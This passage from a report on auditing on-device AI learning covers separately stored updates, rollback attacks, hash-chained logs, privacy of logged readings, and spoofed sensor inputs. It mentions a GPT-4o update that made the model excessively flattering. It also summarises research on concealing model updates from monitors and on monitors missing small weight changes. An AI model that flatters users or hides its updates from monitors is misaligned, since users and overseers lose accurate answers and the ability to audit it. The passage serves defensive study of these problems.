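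Storing learned changes separately makes some of them easier to remove. *Jev-DLC* (2026) keeps a user's corrections in a small, versioned record outside the main model. The software can revoke one correction, reject an update based on an outdated version or clear the whole record. Liu and colleagues use a removable update file, which is less selective because deleting it removes everything in it.

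An attacker might also try to use rollback to reinstall an old version with a known fault, because its signature is still valid. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) tested a similar risk with signed packs of reference documents on a Raspberry Pi 5. Checking the signature and hashes took 4.4 milliseconds and caught altered packs, but these checks alone accepted an older pack, an expired one and one signed with a revoked key.

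A device therefore needs some protected memory of which version is current. *MammothDP* (2026) keeps a hash chain of everything its trusted hardware has processed, and continues only if the chain in the saved state matches a separately stored value. With such a system, a legitimate rollback should add a new entry to the end of the log, because deleting the later entries would look exactly like an attack and destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

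Rollback also requires the maker to be able to reach the device. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. After outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company restored the previous version on its own servers. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, because people had already downloaded the weights. A wristband that updates through its owner's phone falls between these two cases, because a rollback takes effect only when the wristband next connects. And as *MMLA* notes, rollback can't reverse what a system has already done. Restoring a monitor's weights won't repair a pump that failed because the monitor missed a worn bearing.

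### Private data and false inputs

The most useful log, a full set of the wristband's readings, is also the most intrusive because it would show when the owner walked, cycled and pushed a child. Logging only hashes of the readings offers limited protection, since anyone could hash every possible entry and look for a match. If arm swing and vibration each range from 0.0 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1, and there are two possible labels, there are only 882 entries to try.

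Adding a long random number to each reading before hashing prevents such guessing. If the owner later asks to have a reading deleted, the device can erase both the reading and the random number and keep the hash, so the chain stays intact. But nobody could then replay the update that used that reading. A maker has to decide in advance how long to keep the data, and an investigation that starts after that period will have less evidence to examine.

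A log can also accurately record false inputs. SLAPP can show that the approved program read the sensor and trained on the result, but its guarantees don't cover physical attacks or manipulation of the sensor's surroundings. If someone shakes the wristband by hand and labels the movement as walking, every hash and signature will still be valid. They will also be valid after an honest mistake, such as training the pump monitor on a worn bearing. Comparing several sensors or similar devices might reveal the problem, although real differences between sites would also cause disagreements.

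Nagaraj points out that a company that keeps the log has an incentive to hide a large update if reporting it means the company must stop using the model for review. The paper describes six ways of concealing updates and finds that some of the obvious defences don't work. It also proves that any monitoring system with limited sensitivity will miss some sufficiently small changes to the weights. Nagaraj concludes that logs can narrow the scope of periodic audits of the model itself but can't replace them.

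### A faithful record of a bad update

Even a complete and accurate log doesn't show that a model is safe. The wristband would still misread pushchair walks if its log were perfect. Someone has to test the weights in use, and the log helps by identifying those weights and the updates that most need attention.

*Certified but Private* (2026) proves a guarantee about a network's behaviour without revealing its weights, regardless of how it learned them. Producing the proof took 45 seconds for a digit-recognition network with three layers of 20 units. The proof applies to only one set of weights, so a device that updated its weights every minute would need a new proof each time.
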